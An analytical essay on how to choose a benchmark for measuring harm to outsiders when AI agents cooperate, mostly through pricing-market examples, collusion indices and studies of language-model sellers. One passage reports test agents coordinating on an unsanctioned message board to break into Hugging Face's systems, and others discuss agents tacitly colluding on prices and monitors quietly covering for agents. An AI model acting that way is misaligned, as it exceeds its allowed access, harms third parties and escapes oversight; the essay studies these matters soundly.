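# Choosing the benchmark for measuring harm to outsiders from AI agent cooperation

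## Why harm from cooperation needs a benchmark

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and they increasingly deal with one another on behalf of the people and firms that deploy them. Their cooperation may harm outsiders, meaning everyone it affects apart from the agents and the parties they act for. Measuring that harm requires comparing what happened with some other outcome, called the benchmark. (Here, the word does not refer to the tests developers use to rank AI models.) Most of the evidence so far comes from markets, where software sets prices or places trades.

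Suppose two firms sell the same product and each lets an AI agent make its sales decisions. The agents settle into a pattern, and buyers end up paying 48 a unit. We can't tell from the price alone whether this harms the buyers, because that depends on what they would have paid otherwise. The alternative could be that the agents competed harder, that human managers still ran the firms, or that neither firm was big enough to affect the price.

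Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games among three to eight agents, each seeking its own profit and facing the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. These results are good evidence of how the agents behave, but measuring what buyers lose also requires a benchmark price to compare with the one they paid.

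### Two sellers and a price of 48

The two firms sell Q units in total, at a price of P = 100 − Q. This inverse demand function gives the price at which buyers will take exactly Q units. Each additional unit costs either firm 10 to make (its marginal cost), and there are no other costs. Each agent chooses how many units its firm will sell. In the observed outcome, each firm sells 26, so Q is 52 and the price is 48.

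Some buyers gain much more than others at that price. The keenest would have paid almost 100 for a unit, while the last one to buy would have paid only about 48. Consumer surplus is the sum of the gaps between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. With a straight demand line, the gaps form a triangle Q wide and Q high, so consumer surplus is Q²/2, or 1,352 here.

A stage game is a single round in which both agents choose their quantities at the same time. Its one-shot Nash equilibrium is a pair of quantities at which neither agent can gain by changing only its own. If the rival sells r units, an agent earns most by selling (90 − r)/2, so both agents are making their best reply only when each sells 30. The price is then 40 and each earns 900. An agent that moved to 29 or 31 while its rival stayed at 30 would earn 899.

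Selling 26 each is therefore not an equilibrium of the stage game. The best reply to 26 is 32, which would raise that firm's profit from 988 to 1,024. Agents that met only once would have no reason to pass up the extra 36. But these agents meet repeatedly and can react to what happened before, which makes the interaction a repeated game. If one agent cheats and the rival goes back to selling 30 units for good, the cheater gains 36 now but earns 900 instead of 988 in every later round, a loss of 88 each time. Holding back pays as long as the agent's discount factor is above about 0.29, a low threshold. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's.

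A single owner of both firms would sell 45 units in total at a price of 55, the joint-profit maximum, or monopoly outcome. If neither firm could influence the price, each would keep selling as long as the price covered the cost of one more unit, and the price would fall to 10, the price-taking outcome. Before the agents took over, human managers ran the firms less efficiently, at a cost of 25 a unit. They competed without cooperating, and the one-shot Nash equilibrium at that cost is 25 units each at a price of 50.

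| Outcome | Units per firm | Price | Consumer surplus | Profit per firm | Total, buyers and firms | Buyers at 48 compared with this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking | 45 | 10 | 4,050 | 0 | 4,050 | lose 2,698 |
| One-shot Nash | 30 | 40 | 1,800 | 900 | 3,600 | lose 448 |
| **Observed** | 26 | 48 | 1,352 | 988 | 3,328 | – |
| Human managers, cost 25 | 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 625 | 2,500 | gain 102 |
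| Joint-profit maximum | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 | gain 339.5 |

So buyers have lost 2,698, or lost 448, or gained 102, and they paid 48 in every case.

Buyers gain even though the agents are holding back supply, because the agents also cut costs. If the agents had cut costs and then competed, the price would have dropped from 50 to 40, which is worth 550 to buyers. Their cooperation raised the price back to 48 and took away 448 of that 550. A seller is therefore right that buyers are better off than before the agents came, and a buyer is also right that the cooperation took away most of the benefit.

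Another possible benchmark is the social optimum, the outcome that maximises the total payoff of agents and outsiders together (an agent's payoff here is its firm's profit). In this market, the social optimum has the same price and quantity as the price-taking outcome, but the loss against it is 722 rather than 2,698, because 1,976 of what buyers lose becomes profit for the two firms. Nobody receives the remaining 722, which is how much more buyers valued the 38 units the firms did not sell than those units would have cost to make.

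The four benchmarks are the one-shot Nash equilibrium, prices without market power (the price-taking outcome), a world without the agents or their cooperation, and the social optimum. The joint-profit maximum is mostly used instead as the upper end of a scale called the collusion index.

The value of a benchmark can change with the model of the market. The agents in the example choose quantities. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes the other standard case, in which firms choose prices. If the firms have equal costs and buyers see no difference between the products, the equilibrium price equals marginal cost. For the two sellers in the example, the one-shot Nash price would then be 10, and the measured loss would rise from 448 to 2,698 even though buyers paid the same price.

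### What "undesirable cooperation" leaves open

The usual word for cooperation at other people's expense is collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats collusion as "undesirable cooperation", one of three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In the other two, agents fail to work together when people want them to. Collusion arises where people want competition, as in markets.

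Hammond and colleagues concede that collusion has "no universal definition". In general, they write, it means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of one or more others, and the classic examples also break some law, rule or ethical standard. AI collusion may not fit this description, they explain, because it can be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm and existing law may not cover what the agents do. Once intent and illegality are optional, the definition depends mostly on "at the expense of", which doesn't specify the benchmark against which to measure the others' losses. Their stock example, firms that set supra-competitive prices, doesn't specify one either, because a supra-competitive price is a price above the benchmark. If the two sellers charge 48, they are above a benchmark of 40 or 10 but below the 50 that human managers charged while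 competing.

Earlier and later papers use similar wording. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues (2020) warned that agents with better cooperative skills may harm "those who are excluded from the cooperating set", and gave the example of reputation systems that help criminals trust one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the word collusion to autonomous agents that cooperate "in an undesired manner". These phrases identify the subject but don't provide a way to measure the harm.

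Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define "harm", but their definitions leave the benchmark open, just as "undesirable" does. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) starts from utility, a number for how good an outcome is for someone. Under its definition, an event harms a person when it causes that person's utility to fall below a default level. The user of the definition has to choose the default. People may disagree about it, and Beckers and colleagues regard this as a strength of their account.

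Their hospital case shows why. An AI system reads brain scans more accurately overall than human doctors, but sometimes misses a tumour that a surgeon could have removed. One patient dies after such a miss. The family compares this with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. The two sides can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient, because they are using different defaults. A buyer and a seller arguing over the price of 48 are in much the same position.

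Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, likewise make the default action part of the question. They also observe that people ordinarily ask "was that harmful?" as though it needed no comparison, because the setting usually implies one. The implied comparison is obvious for a broken leg, but not for a market that AI agents have just entered and whose costs they have changed.

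A definition of collusion can specify the benchmark. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) define collusion as outcomes in which agents keep their payoffs above the Nash level at the expense of a third party "whose welfare falls below its Nash level". Their formal version compares the third party's total welfare, with later rounds weighted less, to what it would have been if the agents had played the stage-game equilibrium every round. It also requires that the threat of punishment sustains the agents' behavior. The two sellers meet this definition if the threat of retaliation keeps them at 26 units, because buyers get 1,352 a round and would have had 1,800 at the equilibrium. The 102 that buyers gained relative to the human managers doesn't affect the result.

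Bichler and colleagues report that research on algorithmic collusion generally uses the stage-game Nash equilibrium as its baseline. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses an earlier definition of weak and strong collusion that lets the researcher choose the baseline. Writing the benchmark into the definition makes a verdict precise and repeatable, but it does not show that buyers were entitled to expect the Nash level. It also gives no reason to change their mind to someone who thinks the human-run market is the right comparison.

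Another option is to judge conduct without comparing outcomes to a benchmark. A LessWrong forum post, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, argues that collusion is a relative term, which in economics means relative to a world where the firms compete. One commenter objected that dictionaries use a simpler test, defining collusion as a secret agreement. The reply was that friends who secretly plan a surprise party are not colluding unless the guest of honour hates it. The secrecy test avoids the need to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but it only determines whether the word applies. It does not distinguish a loss of 448 from a gain of 102, and it would miss the agents in Anthropic's experiment that matched prices on a public board.

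Looking for threats has a similar problem. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a proof by the computer scientists Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and two colleagues. One seller in their model uses a learning algorithm that leads to competitive prices when every seller uses it. The other picks prices at random, with fixed odds that favour high prices, and never reacts to its rival, so it cannot threaten anyone. Prices still stay high, and neither seller gains by switching to a different algorithm. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, denies that this is collusion, which in his view takes two. He may well be right about the word, but buyers still pay the high prices. The economist Mallesh Pai concludes that without a threat or agreement to point to, a regulator will struggle to say that the prices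 are wrong.

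## Deciding who the outsiders are and what they lose

A regulator who can find neither a threat nor an agreement can still ask who gained from the agents' conduct and who lost. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) based a general definition of collusion on that comparison in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) set the definition out in full before criticising it in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They explain that people usually expect collusion to involve a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a joint benefit at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues kept only the joint benefit at others' expense. They dropped secrecy because victims lose whether or not the agents hide what they are doing, and intention because the definition was meant to work without assuming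 that software has intentions.

The definition covers games in which several agents act over time and each sees only part of what is going on. A joint policy is a set of rules, one for each agent, for what to do in every situation. Call the observed joint policy π′ and the baseline π, and let U be an agent's expected total payoff. Then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π, for a set of colluders C against a set of victims V, if:

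- C has at least two members, V has at least one, and nobody belongs to both;
- U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder;
- U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

It is *strongly collusive* if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria of the game.

Users of the definition have to supply the baseline π. If they pick the one-shot Nash equilibrium, repeated every round, the two sellers' choice of 26 units each is weakly collusive, because both sellers earn more than at the baseline and buyers get less. It is also strongly collusive if the threat of going back to 30 units keeps both sellers at 26, because 26 each and 30 each are then both equilibria of the repeated game (which has many others). But with price-taking as the baseline, even sellers that compete at 30 units each are weakly collusive, because they earn a profit instead of nothing and buyers pay more, though few people would call that collusion.

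The human managers are harder to fit into the definition, which compares two policies within one game. A market where a unit costs 25 to make is a different game from one where it costs 10, so comparing managers with agents requires a game that includes the choice between them. The buyers must also be added as players, because only players can be victims and the example represents buyers only as a demand line.

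### When nobody knows the payoffs

Rose and colleagues object that the definition requires exact knowledge of every agent's payoff. That is a fair assumption for a firm, whose profit can serve as the payoff, but it isn't clear that a language model has a consistent payoff of its own. Rose and colleagues reject the equilibrium condition for a similar reason. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, which applies the definition to a card game, tests only for the weak kind.

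They also object to fixed roles, because an agent may collude in one round and suffer in the next. They argue that it would be enough if at least one agent outside the group ended up worse off. They think agents must communicate in order to collude, but they count watching one another's past moves as communication, so two sellers that follow each other's quantities would qualify.

Their leading example is an attack that took place outside any market. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which took the figure from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).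 The agents were trying to pass a test, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that their efforts did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face clearly lost, but it is hard to show that any agent gained, so the conduct may not even be weakly collusive. The agents were also not natural competitors that had agreed to stop competing, though Hammond and colleagues note that collusion can arise among agents whose interests already align, if people don't want the cooperation.

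The harm to outsiders is Hugging Face's loss compared with the same week without a break-in, a benchmark that is easy to agree on. The missing gain does not matter much for this measurement. OpenAI is not an outsider, because the agents were working for it, even though they also broke into some of its own systems.

Rose and colleagues use labels instead of payoffs to identify harm. An external party, such as the platform's operator, decides which actions are harmful, and a group colludes when its members communicate and then take those actions. This works well for actions such as a break-in. In a market, the labeller has to decide whether selling 26 units is harmful, which depends on what the firms would otherwise have sold. The label therefore still relies on a benchmark, and it doesn't measure how much harm was done.

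They wanted to require that the communication caused the harmful action, but they dropped this condition because testing it means rerunning events without the messages, which is often impossible. Omitting it is understandable for a detection method but leaves a serious gap in a measure of harm, since outsiders might have suffered some of the same losses without the communication.

### Everyone is someone's victim

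The LessWrong post that treats collusion as a relative term raises a simpler objection to the 2023 definition: everyone thinks of themselves as the victim. Suppose an AI agent tries to hack a data centre. A second AI monitoring the first raises the alarm, and a human shuts the hacker down. The monitor and the human are better off than if the attack had succeeded, and the hacker is worse off, so under the definition the monitor and the human have colluded against the hacker.

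This depends on using a successful attack as the baseline. If the baseline is a hacker that never attacks, the human gains nothing from having to stop one, and the definition no longer applies. Most people would prefer that baseline, mainly because they already believe the hacker had no right to what it was trying to take, so choosing a baseline can involve a judgement about who is entitled to what.

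Commenters on the post suggested adding conditions, including a secrecy test. Under this test, a monitor colludes with an agent against a human if it quietly covers for the agent, but not if it openly reports the agent to the human. The post's author had some sympathy for the test, since AIs weaker than people would have to hide their most dangerous coordination, but pointed out that the OpenAI agents had mostly not been trying to hide from humans. Another commenter was sure the agents had wanted to keep their message board secret. Disputes like this bring back the question of intent, which Foxabbott and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

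Another suggestion was to use social disapproval as the test. If two friends improve a business plan by talking it through, their competitors may lose money, but nobody disapproves. People do disapprove if the friends plan a crime. This test gives the right answer for the monitor. However, the commenter also wanted it to cover victimless crimes, so it can apply when no outsider has lost anything.

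*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion as an agent departing from its assigned role because of its interactions with other agents. The monitor isn't colluding under this definition, because its job is to raise the alarm. But neither are the two pricing agents if their job is to earn as much as possible, even though buyers are 448 worse off than at the one-shot Nash equilibrium.

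All these conditions are ways to decide whose losses should count, and anyone measuring harm has to decide that too. In markets, the rival seller is the difficult case.

### Rival sellers and their customers

Firms outside a cartel often gain from it. Wolters Kluwer's *Greater scope for cartel damages recovery* describes umbrella pricing, in which a company outside the cartel charges more than it could in a competitive market because the cartel has raised prices generally. This increases the company's profits at its customers' expense.

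Such customers have gone to court. In 2008 the Austrian authorities fined several companies, including Kone, Otis and Schindler, for fixing prices. ÖBB-Infrastruktur, a subsidiary of the Austrian railways, had bought its lifts and escalators from other suppliers. Agence Europe's *Cartel members must pay damages for price rises caused* reports that the company still claimed about €1.84 million from the cartel's members because it thought those suppliers would have charged less without the cartel.

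Austrian law excluded claims of this kind because it treated the independent decision of a supplier outside the cartel to raise its price as breaking the causal link. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Kone AG and Others v ÖBB-Infrastruktur AG* (2014) that cartel members can be liable for these losses. According to the National Law Review, the claimant has to show that collusion inflated the market price and that the inflated price led the outside supplier to charge more. Rose and colleagues had to give up this kind of causal condition.

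Suppose a small third firm sells 5 units to its own loyal customers and always matches the agents' price. These customers buy at any of the prices below, so the rest of the example stays the same.

| Outsiders | Price of 48 compared with 40 (one-shot Nash) | Price of 48 compared with 50 (human managers) |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' customers | lose 448 | gain 102 |
| The small firm's customers | lose 40 | gain 10 |
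| The small firm | gains 40 | loses 10 |
| All outsiders together | lose 448 | gain 102 |

With a benchmark of 40, all buyers together lose 488. If the small firm counts as an outsider, its gain cancels its customers' loss and the total falls to 448, the same as if those customers had lost nothing. A single total therefore hides the loss to these customers, who are in the same position as ÖBB-Infrastruktur.

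With a benchmark of 50, the small firm is the only loser. If the choice between managers and agents is part of the game, someone using the 2023 definition can name that firm as the victim, and the agents then count as weakly collusive even though every buyer pays less. A test that requires only that someone outside the group is worse off gives the same result. Almost any change in a market hurts somebody, so such a test will find harm in nearly every case. Outsiders as a whole gain 102, so a test based on their total would not count this case as harmful.

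American competition law excludes some losses of this kind. OpenJurist's *Usa Petroleum Company v. Atlantic Richfield Company* quotes the rule from the US Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat*. The plaintiffs in *Brunswick* complained that an illegal merger had reduced their profits by keeping failing competitors in business. The Court required them to show "injury of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent", which does not include profits lost because competition continues. The small firm's loss of 10 looks similar, since the price fell only because the agents made production cheaper.

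It makes sense to report losses to buyers and rival sellers separately, and to count a rival's loss as harm only when the cooperation caused it. A rival that loses customers to a cheaper product has a real loss, but not one caused by cooperation.

### Price paid and purchases no longer made

The simplest measure of what buyers lose is the extra money they pay. The two agents' customers pay 8 more than the one-shot Nash price of 40 on each of 52 units, or 416 in total. Their loss in consumer surplus is 448, because they also lose 32 of surplus on purchases they no longer make.

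At a price of 40 they would have bought 60 units. The 8 units they no longer buy were worth between 40 and 48 each to them, so on each one they lose the difference between its value and 40. These losses form a triangle 8 wide and 8 high, with an area of 32. A buyer who would have paid 45 loses 5, but anyone adding up overpayments from sales records will miss that loss because the buyer made no purchase.

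Leaving out 32 of 448 is a small error, but the error grows with the square of the price difference, because a larger increase drives away more buyers and also takes more from each of them. When the benchmark is the price-taking price of 10, purchases no longer made account for 722 of the 2,698 that buyers lose, so counting only overpayment would miss more than a quarter of the loss. Price alone is therefore a reasonable shortcut only when the benchmark is close to the observed price or when buyers rarely stop buying.

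Consumer surplus is harder to calculate than overpayment because it requires knowing how much buyers would have bought at prices they never saw, while overpayment requires only the benchmark price and the sales records. It also counts a loss of 8 the same whether the household is poor or rich. If that difference matters, losses to poor and rich buyers need to be measured separately, just as losses to buyers and rival sellers do.

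When a loss has no price, the payoff in a task can sometimes be used to measure it. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a coalition within a team of language-model agents falls short of the best result the team could have achieved by cooperating. This score makes runs of the same task easy to compare, but a lost point may not mean the same thing in another task. Hugging Face had no such score, so its losses would have to be listed one by one, from the data the agents reached to the hours its staff spent on repairs. Only some of these losses have an obvious value in money.

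## Measuring harm from the one-shot Nash equilibrium

Losses are easiest to measure in a simulated market, because the researcher wrote the demand function and knows what buyers would buy at every price. Most research on pricing algorithms uses simulated markets, with the one-shot Nash equilibrium as the benchmark. Much of it follows the method of *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) and changes only the sellers or some details of the market.

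### Computing the collusion index

The first step is to specify demand and costs. Calvano and colleagues used two sellers whose products differ slightly, so some buyers prefer the dearer one. Each buyer takes one of the products or neither. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1]

Economists call this logit demand. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. The parameter μ, here 0.25, controls how much buyers care about the differences between the products. As μ approaches zero, all buyers go to the cheaper seller. Each unit costs 1 to make.

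At the one-shot Nash equilibrium, each seller's price is its best reply to the other's. A seller that raises its price earns more per unit but loses some buyers, and these effects balance when p − 1 = μ/(1 − q). Both sellers satisfy this condition at a price of 1.473, where each earns 0.223 per round (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025, *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

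Researchers usually solve such conditions by computer. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) starts from random prices, replaces each seller's price with its best reply to the other's, and repeats until the prices stop changing. The same method works for the two sellers in the running example, where the best reply to a rival selling r units is to sell (90 − r)/2. If both start at 45 units, they move to 22.5, then 33.75, then about 28.1, and settle at 30.

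The researcher then finds the joint-profit maximum. A single owner of both products doesn't mind if a buyer switches from one to the other, only if the buyer buys neither. The condition becomes p − 1 = μ/q₀, where q₀ is the share of buyers who buy neither. This gives a price of 1.925 and a profit of 0.337 per product.

Calvano and colleagues had the sellers use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, and the discount factor was 0.95. A session ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds, which took about 850,000 rounds on average in a typical setting. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

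The last step is to place the sellers' average profit after they have settled on a scale:

collusion index = (observed profit − one-shot Nash profit) / (joint-profit-maximum profit − one-shot Nash profit)

A score of 0 means the sellers earned the Nash profit, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopolist. Calvano and colleagues' programs scored between 0.70 and 0.90 depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented, with an average of 0.85 in the setting the researchers studied most closely. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to send messages, but they learned to punish a price cut for a limited time and then gradually return to high prices.

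Calvano and colleagues also tested programs that had little or no reason to cooperate. When they cut the discount factor to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. Even that overstates the cooperation, because the programs could pick from only 15 prices and the exact Nash price was not among them. The nearest were about 1.467 and 1.505, and two sellers charging 1.505 score 0.12 just because of the rounding. Scores within about 0.1 of zero therefore mean little in this market.

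The high scores of 2020 depended on the algorithm. Deng and colleagues found that programs using deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, generally settled closer to the Nash price. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) tested bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profit on the prices they have tried. Most reached Nash prices or came close. The exception was UCB, mainly when every seller used it.

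### Profit, price and what buyers lose

The index measures how much firms' profits rise, which can differ from how much buyers lose. In the running example, cooperation raised each firm's profit by 88 out of a possible 112.5, for an index of 0.78. The price rose by 8 out of a possible 15, or 0.53. Buyers lost 448 of the 787.5 in consumer surplus they would have lost under a monopoly, or 0.57. Reading 0.78 as "78% of the harm of a monopoly" therefore overstates the harm to buyers by more than a third.

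Profit covers more of the distance from Nash to monopoly than price does, because the first price increases add the most profit. Near the monopoly price, a further increase adds little profit because the lost sales almost cancel the higher margin. If the price has gone a fraction x of the way from Nash to monopoly, the profit index in this market is 1 − (1 − x)², so sellers that go half the way in price collect three quarters of the extra profit.

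The same thing happens with logit demand. If Calvano and colleagues' two sellers had both charged the same constant price, a profit index of 0.85 would correspond to a price of about 1.77. That price is 65% of the way from the one-shot Nash price to the monopoly price, and consumer surplus falls by 68% of the amount it would fall under monopoly.

The profit index is much more misleading when prices go above the monopoly level. Suppose the two firms in the running example charged 70. Each would sell 15 units and earn 900, the same as the Nash profit, so the index would be 0. Consumer surplus would be 450, less than half its level at the monopoly price. Profit-maximising firms would have no reason to charge this much, but some language models have set prices above the monopoly level.

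### Language models as sellers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four language models set prices. They were the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek available in September 2026. Each market had four competing firms and the same logit demand as in Calvano and colleagues, but with four products. Lee told each model to maximise long-run profit and gave it a table of the last 20 rounds and its own short notes. The models never saw the demand function and could not message their rivals. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50.

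The table shows how far six of the eleven combinations moved from the Nash outcome (0) toward the monopoly outcome (1). Lee's consumer-surplus scale puts Nash at 1 and monopoly at 0, so the last column reverses it.

| Sellers | Profit | Price | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
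| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 1.78 | 1.11 |

Buyers in the GPT markets were worse off on average than under a monopoly, although these markets look like the most competitive in the table by profit alone. Prices in 14 of the 20 GPT runs drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Four of the Gemini runs got stuck at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini seller opened. Lee recommends reporting a price index and a count of outcomes by type alongside the profit index. The last column is the one to use for harm to outsiders, and anyone who can calculate the Nash profit in a simulation can calculate it too.

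The effect of mixing different models is less clear. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 in profit and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, markets with one seller of each model scored well below the single-model average. The results for particular pairs are suggestive, but none is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Lee made.

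The index for a whole market also doesn't show how profits are divided among the sellers. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. That small gap was enough to give DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. DeepSeek gained more from the high prices, even though Gemini did more to keep them high. This difference matters to a regulator deciding whom to fine, but not to the buyers.

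How a firm sets up its model can matter as much as which model it picks. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that see every past price, including their rivals', with agents that get a summary of their own results. Agents that saw all the prices and named a new one each round came close to the monopoly price in the logit market. Agents that got summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds ended up near the Nash price in a market for identical goods. The information agents saw seems to explain most of the difference, since asking them for a set of probabilities instead of a single price left prices high.

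These experiments use two scales with different zero points. In the logit market, 0 is the one-shot Nash price, which is 47% above cost in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller version. In the market for identical goods, 0 is cost. A score of 0.3 therefore represents different amounts of harm on the two scales.

Tian studied what happens when a firm's software improves its own instructions. Two language-model sellers competed in a series of markets, and another model read the records and rewrote their shared strategic advice. After three rounds of rewriting, the sellers' prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit, but total profit did not change significantly.

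It is hard to tell from how evenly sellers share their profit whether buyers are worse off. In the running example, the price is 48 whether the firms sell 32 and 20 units or 26 each. Moving to the equal split changes their profits from 1,216 and 760 to 988 each, which brings both closer to the monopoly share of 1,012.5 while buyers pay the same price. Better coordination could still hurt buyers later by making high prices last longer, but the evenness of the split doesn't show that.

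### When the stage game has several equilibria

The two firms in the running example have a single one-shot equilibrium, but other stage games have several, each of which can give a different Nash benchmark.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment on whether people would hand their pricing to an algorithm that had learned to collude. Two firms with no production costs each pick a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers each want one unit, will pay at most 4, and buy from the cheaper firm. If the prices are equal, each firm gets 30 buyers.

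Both firms charging 2 is an equilibrium. Each earns 60, and a firm that drops to 1 wins all sixty buyers but still earns only 60. Both charging 1 is also an equilibrium, because a firm that undercuts has to give its product away. Both charging 0 is a third, because neither firm can earn anything by changing only its own price. At 3, each firm earns 90 but could earn 120 by dropping to 2, so the highest equilibrium price is 2, compared with a monopoly price of 4.

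Suppose both firms charge 3:

| One-shot equilibrium used as benchmark | Collusion index | Buyers' loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 180 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 120 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 60 |

Choosing one equilibrium rather than another triples the measured loss. The index changes less because its denominator also changes, so it understates how much the choice affects the loss.

Normann and colleagues treat 0, 1 and 2 as competitive prices and only 3 and 4 as supra-competitive, which in effect sets the benchmark at the highest equilibrium. The advantage is that sellers are never blamed for a price they could have reached without cooperating. There is also a case for 1, because the algorithm goes to that price after a rival cheats, so it is a reasonable guess at what these sellers would charge without cooperation. The case for 0 is that the other two equilibria exist only because firms can't cut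 their prices by less than a whole unit. If they could, they would keep undercutting each other slightly until the price reached zero.

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner also take the highest equilibrium when there are several. In their version of the logit duopoly, prices move in steps of 0.05. Both 1.45 and 1.50 are then equilibria, and they use 1.50. The choice hardly matters here: a price of 1.70 is 50% of the way to their monopoly price from 1.50, and 56% from 1.45. With finer price steps the gap between such equilibria shrinks, so this kind of ambiguity is mostly a problem in experiments with only a few possible prices. (Repeated play creates many more equilibria, and finer steps do not get rid of those.)

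When the equilibria are far apart, it is sensible to report the loss against both the highest and the lowest. In the delegation experiment, reporting a loss of between 60 and 180 a round is more honest than reporting an index of 0.5.

### More sellers lower the benchmark

Adding sellers changes the measured harm even if buyers still pay the same price. Suppose more firms with the same cost of 10 join the running example, and all the firms together still sell 52 units at 48. The monopoly price stays at 55, but the one-shot Nash price falls.

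| Number of sellers | One-shot Nash price | Buyers' loss at 48 | Profit index at 48 | Each firm's gain from full monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 448 | 0.78 | 112.5 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 926 | 0.90 | 168.75 |
| 4 | 28 | 1,240 | 0.93 | 182.25 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 1,995 | 0.96 | 135.6 |

With ten sellers, the same price of 48 counts as more than four times as much harm as it does with two, because ten competing firms would have charged buyers much less than two would.

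The last column shows how much each firm gains if the group moves from competition to full monopoly. This gain from cooperating rises until there are four sellers, even though more firms share the monopoly profit. Between two sellers and four, each firm's share of the monopoly profit halves from 1,012.5 to 506.25, while its competitive profit drops by almost two thirds, from 900 to 324.

Cooperation may be harder to maintain with more sellers, though. In Lee's market with four sellers, a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold the monopoly price raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and lowers each rival's to 0.08. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion fell as the number of sellers rose but remained substantial with three or four. For the UCB algorithm, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner found that high prices largely disappeared with more than three sellers.

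Comparing index scores across markets of different sizes is risky because the Nash and monopoly benchmarks can both change. With logit demand, going from two sellers to four lowers the Nash price from 1.47 to 1.33 but raises the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.05, since buyers with more products to choose from are less likely to buy nothing. If every seller charges 1.77, the profit index is 0.86 with two sellers and 0.78 with four, but the loss in consumer surplus relative to Nash rises from 0.27 to 0.42. A researcher who looked only at the index would conclude that the sellers were doing less harm in the larger market. Studies that vary the number of sellers should therefore report the consumer surplus loss alongside the index.

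### What the benchmark isolates and what it assumes

The main argument for the one-shot Nash benchmark is that it separates cooperation from ordinary market power. In the running example, two firms that never cooperate still charge 40 for a product that costs 10 to make, because there are only two of them. That price leaves buyers 2,250 worse off than a price of 10 would. The Nash benchmark leaves out this loss and counts only the further 448 they lose when the agents cooperate. This suits a regulator investigating the agents' conduct, because the regulator can order two firms to stop cooperating but can't order a third to enter the market.

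A researcher who knows demand and costs can also calculate the benchmark without any record of past prices. Many learning algorithms end up near it in simulations, so it is more than a theoretical ideal. Calvano and colleagues' programs did so when they had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a rival.

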